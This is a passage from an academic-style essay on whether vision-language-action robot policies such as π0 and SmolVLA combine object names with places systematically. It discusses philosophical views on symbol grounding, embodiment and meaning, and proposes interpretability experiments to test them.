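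Readable labels don't show that a model's representations have parts, either. The OpenVLA probes for statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" would work even if each whole statement had a single direction without parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the same warning about network diagrams, where a node's label may have a structure that the node lacks.

A better test varies which objects appear in which places. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested SmolVLA this way, using a simulated robot arm that was told which of five objects to grasp from a table with five regions. During training, each object appeared in three of the regions. In the test it appeared in the other two, so every object and region was familiar but the combination was new. Each condition had 100 rollouts.

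| Result | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

A robot that chose a region at random would have reached the right object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA reached it 2% of the time, so it must have been heading for places it had learned to associate with the object's name.

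Emukpere and colleagues also trained policies with objects placed anywhere on the table, which removes the association. SmolVLA still succeeded only 2% of the time, even with 100,000 demonstrations, and π0.5 succeeded 6% of the time. They take this as further evidence that the policies can grasp but do not connect the instruction to the object. The new pairings are stronger evidence for this than the random placements, where the two policies seldom grasped anything (12% and 15% of rollouts).

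Other parts of a robot's behaviour do recombine. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, gave π0 20 new tasks, each of which joined a grasp from one training task to a destination from another. π0 succeeded in 9% of rollouts. Li then averaged the activations at the instruction's words over demonstrations of each of the two original tasks, giving T₁ and T₂, and at every step added

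(1 − 2α)·(T₁ − T₂)

to the activations, with α rising from 0 to 1 during the rollout. This pushes the policy towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end. Success rose to 83%. Much of the improvement doesn't require access to the activations, since simply switching from the first task's instruction to the second's halfway through gave 69%. In both cases Li supplied the order and the timing, so π0 contains pieces that can be recombined but doesn't recombine them itself.

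The pieces are places rather than objects, though. Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle used to stand, moved the bottle elsewhere, and gave π0 the instruction and the activations for picking up the bottle. The policy picked up the juice. In π0, "wine bottle" contributes the same place each time, as compositionality requires. But by Newell and Simon's definition, the words do not designate the bottle, because the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on where the bottle is.

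*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and adds a system that identifies the object an instruction refers to and guides the arm to it. Success on recombined tasks rose by between 55.5 and 56.8 percentage points across three backbones in simulation, and from 15% to 90% on a physical robot. The policies could evidently still carry out the movements once the added system had connected the name to the object. This fits a division of labour in which an explicit system binds names to objects and a network controls movement, although a better-trained network might do both.

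### An experiment on both sides' terms

These failures aren't evidence that networks in general can't be systematic. Language models of a similar design bind names to countries that never appeared with them in training, and little in SmolVLA's training required it to separate objects from places. The failures are also consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, whose third step allows for a network that can find the soup on the left but not on the right.

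A more decisive experiment would start with a policy that succeeds. Researchers could train it on scenes that pair objects with many places, hold out some pairings, and confirm that the policy handles those too. They could then extract a location vector for each place, as *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* does, and swap the vectors for the soup and the butter while the robot is running.

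If the arm then went to the butter's place when told to fetch the soup, even for pairings it had never seen, the policy would have separate parts that cause its behaviour. That would meet much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a symbolic system. They would call the network an implementation of such a system, and connectionists would answer that the network had learned its parts from data and that these parts, unlike symbols, blend into one another. The two sides would then agree about what is inside the network and disagree mainly about what to call it.

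A policy that handles every new pairing even though no such exchange works would count against the symbolic view, because it would be systematic without the parts that are supposed to explain systematicity. Researchers would have to search thoroughly before concluding that the parts are absent, since they could miss one by describing it in the wrong terms, as happened at first with Othello-GPT's board.

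## Does meaning require perception and action?

When an instruction mentions the wine bottle, π0's arm goes to the place where the bottle used to stand. Whether "wine bottle" means anything to π0 depends on what meaning requires. A common answer is that it requires a body that senses and acts, but people who give this answer may be defending any of three claims:

- A symbol has meaning for a system only if the system's senses connect it to the things it stands for.
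- Concepts consist partly of sensory and motor states, so thinking about a hammer reuses some of the states involved in seeing or swinging one.
- Cognition is skilled engagement with the world, and it needs few inner representations or none.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit someone to the others. Someone could hold that "hammer" gets its meaning through the senses but that the concept itself contains nothing sensory. Anyone who asks how inner symbols connect to the world assumes that such symbols exist, which defenders of skilled engagement often deny.

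### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some of the shapes with others. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

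One objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. This reply assumes that a person must share any understanding that arises from rules he carries out, and Searle's critics reject that assumption.

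The robot reply, which supposes that the program controls a robot with a camera and limbs, matters more here. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot's head and manipulate the symbols without knowing that some came from the camera or that some of his answers moved the arm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, on which a symbol can stand for cups because of how cups affect it, even if the man inside can't tell that it does. Searle and his critics therefore disagree about whether meaning has to be apparent to whatever manipulates the symbols, and giving OpenVLA a better camera would not change either side's answer.

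In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have meaning for a system itself rather than only for the people who interpret it. He compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where unfamiliar symbols are defined only by other unfamiliar symbols. He proposed connecting the names of basic categories to sensory representations, including the features that distinguish members of a category from everything else. Other words could then get their meaning from descriptions. For example, a system that can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from "striped horse". If Harnad is right, a robot's backbone wouldn't need camera images of everything it has read about for the words to have meaning.

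*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applies a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one castaway. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They argue that the octopus cannot learn this relation because it has encountered only the expressions.

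They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and therefore retells the story with an octopus that the castaways never detect. This version no longer predicts behaviour, so no test of a model's output would count for or against it.

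The disputed premise is that the form of a text gives no usable evidence about anything outside it. Llama 2 learned the approximate latitudes and longitudes of places from text, which counts against a strong version of this premise. But a structural match between a model's vectors and the world isn't enough to make the vectors refer to the world. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, some mapping between two sets of things is trivially easy to find, so something else must make an arrangement of vectors refer to European cities in particular. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

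### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning is mainly a matter of reference. In their example, a postage stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, and it would still be a stamp because of its role in paying for and delivering mail. Similarly, "force" in physics gets much of its meaning from its relation to mass and acceleration. If concepts get their meaning from such relations, a model that represents the relations between stamps, letters and delivery has part of the meaning of "stamp".

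Critics object on different grounds. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) says this theory applies most naturally to logical words such as "and", which don't refer to anything, and argues that even "and" has no meaning when a language model outputs it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. So a model has to treat "the plate is under the cup" as following from "the cup is on the plate", not just place "cup" near "plate".

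The same relations between words can also fit more than one world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a model's training text. The relations between words would hardly change, apart from a few facts such as which hand most people write with. A text model could still answer most questions correctly, but a robot that inherited its use of the two words would reach for the wrong plate when asked for the one on the left. Wulff and Cangelosi's finding in GR00T illustrates this, since reversing a direction barely changed the overall arrangement of activations but greatly changed the predicted movement. Relations may supply much of what "left" means, but a robot also needs a link between the word and one side of its workspace.

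### Meaning from a history of training

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A word can be linked to the thing it refers to, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to a common understanding between speakers, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the link between a word and what it refers to solves Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution links one inner state to another, sensory one, but does not explain how the sensory state comes to be about anything.

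*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, sets two conditions for such a link. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke has no such function. Nerve cells that detect edges do represent edges, because evolution selected them for detecting edges. Only a state with such a function can misrepresent something, as one of these cells does when it is active and there is no edge.

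They argue that a text-only model can meet both conditions. Its information about uranium comes through human writers, as most people's does. For the selection condition, they point mainly to fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers. Internal states that help the model give such answers survive this training because of the information they carry. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in limited domains, such as a board game where the model has to track the board.

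They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. To illustrate why it isn't sufficient, they imagine an implant that records all the sensations and movements of millions of people. A network trained to continue these recordings would link "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it would only have learned to predict records of other people's interactions with the world.

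A VLA trained on demonstrations is a small version of this network. But in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat Physical Intelligence's models as a promising case, on the grounds that training keeps some internal states because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a certain way. This overstates what imitation learning does. π0's training compares its predicted movement with the recorded one, without running the robot to check whether the bottle reaches the basket. Training favors successful movements because the operators usually succeeded in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning fits the description better, since the agent's reward depends on the results of its own actions.

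The account also leaves it unclear what "wine bottle" means to π0. During fine-tuning, the bottle was always in its usual place, so a state that carried information about either the bottle or the place would have helped equally. The training history therefore doesn't settle whether, when someone moves the bottle, π0 misrepresents where it is or correctly represents its usual place. Philosophers have the same problem with frogs. Frogs snap at any small dark moving thing, so it is hard to say whether a frog's visual state means "fly". Robot researchers can at least change the history by training a second policy on bottles in many places.

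Others question whether the account achieves enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it isn't evidence that the model understands language, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak suggested that the conditions are too easy to meet. For example, engineers also choose the internal states of a PID controller, a standard device for holding a speed or temperature steady, because those states guide successful behaviour.

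### Thought without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces the case against thought in language models to two premises, that the models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. He mainly attacks the second. He imagines a being that has never had senses or mental imagery and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers finds nothing incoherent in this, and he holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise.

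One such reason would be a discovery that all concepts, even "two", consist partly of sensory states. Chalmers thinks the evidence supports this for some human concepts but not for mathematical ones. A critic could still reject his step from what we can conceive to what is possible. Chalmers also accepts that even if some being could think without senses, a transformer trained on text might not be one.

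His argument also implies that a thinker without senses couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "walking", and perhaps not space as people experience it. If it could read and write, it could refer to water or Barack Obama through other people's use of the words, just as someone who has only read about them can. By his account, a text-only model could be capable of some thought while lacking some of what a robot needs.

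Chalmers also mentions evidence that researchers can adapt a language model's representations for physical action with only brief training. Developers build policies from language models, but in Driess and colleagues' test, a policy with a frozen backbone never succeeded. The representations a model uses to describe movement may have to change considerably before it can use them to control movement.

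Chalmers is more hesitant about images. A multimodal model receives both pictures and sentences as sequences of numbers, so it is puzzling why only the pictures should give it sensory concepts. He tentatively suggests that a text-only model might also count as sensing if it processed a good enough written version of an image file.

### Are concepts partly sensory and motor?

In 1999, Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people think by partly re-enacting perception. Thinking about a hammer would reactivate some of the brain states involved in seeing, holding and swinging one. Brain scans gave this idea some support. In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller found that reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated motor regions close to those for moving the tongue, fingers and feet.

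Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza replied in 2008 that such activity might follow from understanding a word rather than being part of it. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard the bell, but nobody concludes that salivating is part of recognising a bell. Activity could likewise spread from an abstract concept of kicking to the brain regions that control the foot. They also pointed to patients with brain damage who can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. They still thought that sensory and motor information enriches a concept when someone uses it.

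Their objection applies to interpretability. If a probe decodes "closing the gripper" from a model's activations while the model processes the word "grasp", the gripper feature may be part of how the model understands the word, or it may be a by-product. To find out which, researchers have to remove the feature and test whether the model understands the word less well.

People blind from birth can learn a lot about how things look. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size and shape but agreed much less about colour. Colour is easy to put into words, so they would have agreed more about it if the blind participants had simply memorised descriptions. The blind participants seem instead to have inferred much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal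 it is. A later study from the same research group found that blind people reason much as sighted people do about why things have the colours they do, for example when judging whether two objects of the same unfamiliar kind would be the same colour.

In 2020, Xiaoying Wang and colleagues reported that a region of the left temporal lobe carried information about the typical colours of fruit and vegetables in both sighted people and people born blind. Regions that process visible colour carried this information only in sighted people. This suggests that sighted people store colour knowledge in two forms, one of which can be learned from language alone.

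A robot built from a language model might also represent a concept in two forms, one from text and one from images. That could explain why Jin and colleagues couldn't steer π0.5 towards red chips, since the neurons that favour the word "red" may not be the ones that respond to red objects. The idea also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that language models match human ratings least well on sensory and motor properties.

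### Doing without representations

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the room doesn't have to store a description of it. He built controllers in layers that each connected sensing to action without a central model of the room. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

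One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between its fingers, and its arm drew back whenever the hand closed. The arm didn't need a message that the robot had found a can. If a person put a can between the fingers, the robot took it away as if it had found the can itself.

Like Herbert, OpenVLA works only from what the camera currently shows. But policies that reach for an object's old position rely on stored information when they could use the current camera image, which is the opposite of what Brooks recommended.

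In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further and denied that the mind's job is to represent a world already divided into objects and properties. They argued that an animal's body and its history of action determine what matters to it, and so which distinctions exist for it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, and the flowers and the bees' vision evolved together. This view, called enactivism, gives researchers a reason not to expect the features of a robot policy to match human categories. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider it possible that such systems have contents that don't match human concepts.

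Tim van Gelder gave the best-known example of control without representation in 1995. A steam engine has to turn at a steady speed even though its load and steam pressure vary. A computer could manage this by repeating a series of steps: measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to adjust the throttle, and adjust it. James Watt's governor does none of these. It has a vertical spindle that turns with the engine and two hinged arms with heavy balls at the ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. When it slows down, they drop and the throttle opens. With θ for the angle of the arms, the equation for their movement is

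d²θ/dt² = (nω)²·cos θ·sin θ − (g/l)·sin θ − r·dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down, and the third damps the motion. At a constant speed, the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l·(nω)²). With arms 0.3 metres long and a spindle turning at 8 radians per second, that is about 59 degrees. At 7 radians per second, it is about 48.

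Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms on a Watt governor represents the speed of the steam engine it regulates. The angle and the speed match only when the engine is running steadily, and each continuously affects how the other changes. He suggested that cognition may work in the same way and that differential equations may explain it better than representations do. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the throttle uses that information.

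The standard tests of interpretability would support Bechtel's view. At a steady speed, a probe could calculate the speed from the arms' angle without error, and lifting the arms by hand would slow the engine. Van Gelder could accept both results, because he denies that they are enough to make something a representation.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued in 1994 that examples of this kind are too easy. A governor constantly responds to and acts on something physically present. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these, such as planning next week's shopping, involve things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. Others require a system to treat alike things that share no simple physical property, such as the valuable objects in a room. A system that solves such problems needs some inner state to stand in for what its senses don't supply.

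The navigation agents fit this distinction. Wijmans and colleagues found a rough map in the memories of blind agents but no conclusive evidence of one in agents with a depth camera. The Sokoban agent, which has to look ahead, represents where its boxes will go. So Brooks may be right about reaching for a can in plain view but wrong about fetching one from a closed cupboard.

### Learning from one's own actions

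In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston argued that whether a system learns by acting or only from records matters more than how many kinds of data it receives. They call current generative models passive because these models learn statistical patterns from data that others have collected. Living organisms must predict and control what their own actions will make them sense in order to survive. They can also test their beliefs by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to genuine understanding.

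Varela, Thompson and Rosch supported their view with an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on kittens raised in the dark. The kittens spent time in a lit apparatus in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked, wearing a harness that moved the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked used their vision normally, but those that had been carried didn't put out their paws as a surface approached or avoid a drop.

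Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney ran a similar comparison in 2021 with agents that play Atari games. One agent learned by playing. A second agent of the same design learned from the same stream of experience but never chose an action during training. In most games the passive agent played much worse, and letting it learn partly from its own play narrowed the gap. A passive agent can keep an error that its data don't reveal but that it would discover by acting on its own estimates.

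A VLA trained on someone else's recorded demonstrations acts in response to each new camera image, but its weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from its own actions. For Pezzulo and colleagues, it is therefore closer to a language model than to an animal. Some developers now add reinforcement learning. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* found that this helped OpenVLA more than further imitation did, both in interpreting unfamiliar tasks and in carrying them out. The result is about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the policy's internal features changed as Pezzulo and colleagues would expect.

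### What each view predicts inside a network

None of these thinkers made predictions about VLAs in the works discussed here, but their views suggest some.

| View | Before robot training | After robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols need sensory links (Harnad) | In a text-only model, words connect only to words | A word affects movement through features that respond to the object in view |
| Meaning is conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Relations between concepts are in place | They survive, even for concepts that robots never encounter |
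| Reference needs information and selection (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Some states carry information that helps produce accurate answers | States that help with control persist or acquire new functions |
| Concepts are partly motor (Barsalou) | Action words lack a motor component | Removing grasping features also impairs understanding of "grasp" |
| Motor activity follows understanding (Mahon and Caramazza) | Action words may have most of their meaning | Removing the same features impairs movement but not understanding |
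| Skilled engagement (Brooks, van Gelder) | No clear prediction | Few maps or plans where the camera supplies what the task needs |
| Understanding comes from acting (Pezzulo and colleagues) | Patterns from recorded data | Little change after imitation; learning by acting adds predictions of the agent's own effects |

Researchers have partly tested Harnad's prediction. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with blocked routes showed that an object's name affects π0.5's movement partly through the sight of the object and partly through a remembered place. The attention pattern behind the visual link already exists in PaliGemma, which learned from images but never controlled a robot arm. This supports a role for perception in meaning, but not a role for action.

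There is less evidence for conceptual role. Häon and colleagues found word patterns as often in π0's neurons as in PaliGemma's, but they didn't measure relations between concepts. A better test would take words that have no use in robot training, such as "mortgage" and "uranium", and compare the relations between their vectors before and after that training. It should also check the inferences the model makes with these words, because nearby vectors alone don't establish conceptual role.

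Testing the disagreement between Barsalou and his critics requires a policy that can still answer questions. OpenVLA processes words and movements in the same layers but outputs only movements. π0.5 can write subtasks, but its backbone receives nothing from the action expert when the model runs, so the expert's activations can't be part of how the backbone understands "grasp". A suitable model would produce text and action tokens through the same layers. Researchers could remove the features that make the gripper close, ask the model what a person can pick up with one hand, and compare the results with those from removing random features of the same size. If the model moved badly but answered well, that would support Mahon and Caramazza's view.

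To test Pezzulo and colleagues' view, researchers could repeat the kitten experiment with robot policies. One policy would learn by acting, and an identical one would learn from the first one's recordings. Researchers could then give both policies the same scene, impose different movements, and check whether the activations predict a different outcome for each movement. Molinari and colleagues couldn't show this with their probes of OpenVLA because each of their scenes had only one course of action.

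No probe can settle some other parts of the dispute. Philosophers often imagine a Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Chalmers describes two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, whose word "water" refers to different substances. If he is right, two networks with the same weights and activations could refer to different things, and a probe would give the same result for both. Nor could a probe establish whether a network meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's history condition, because a network whose weights came about by pure chance could match a trained one but would have no history of selection.

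Experiments can't refute Searle's conclusion either. Suppose researchers found a feature in a robot policy that tracked cups under all conditions, connected them to the word "cup" and controlled every grasp. Searle could still say that the robot only manipulates numbers, as he manipulated Chinese characters in his thought experiment.
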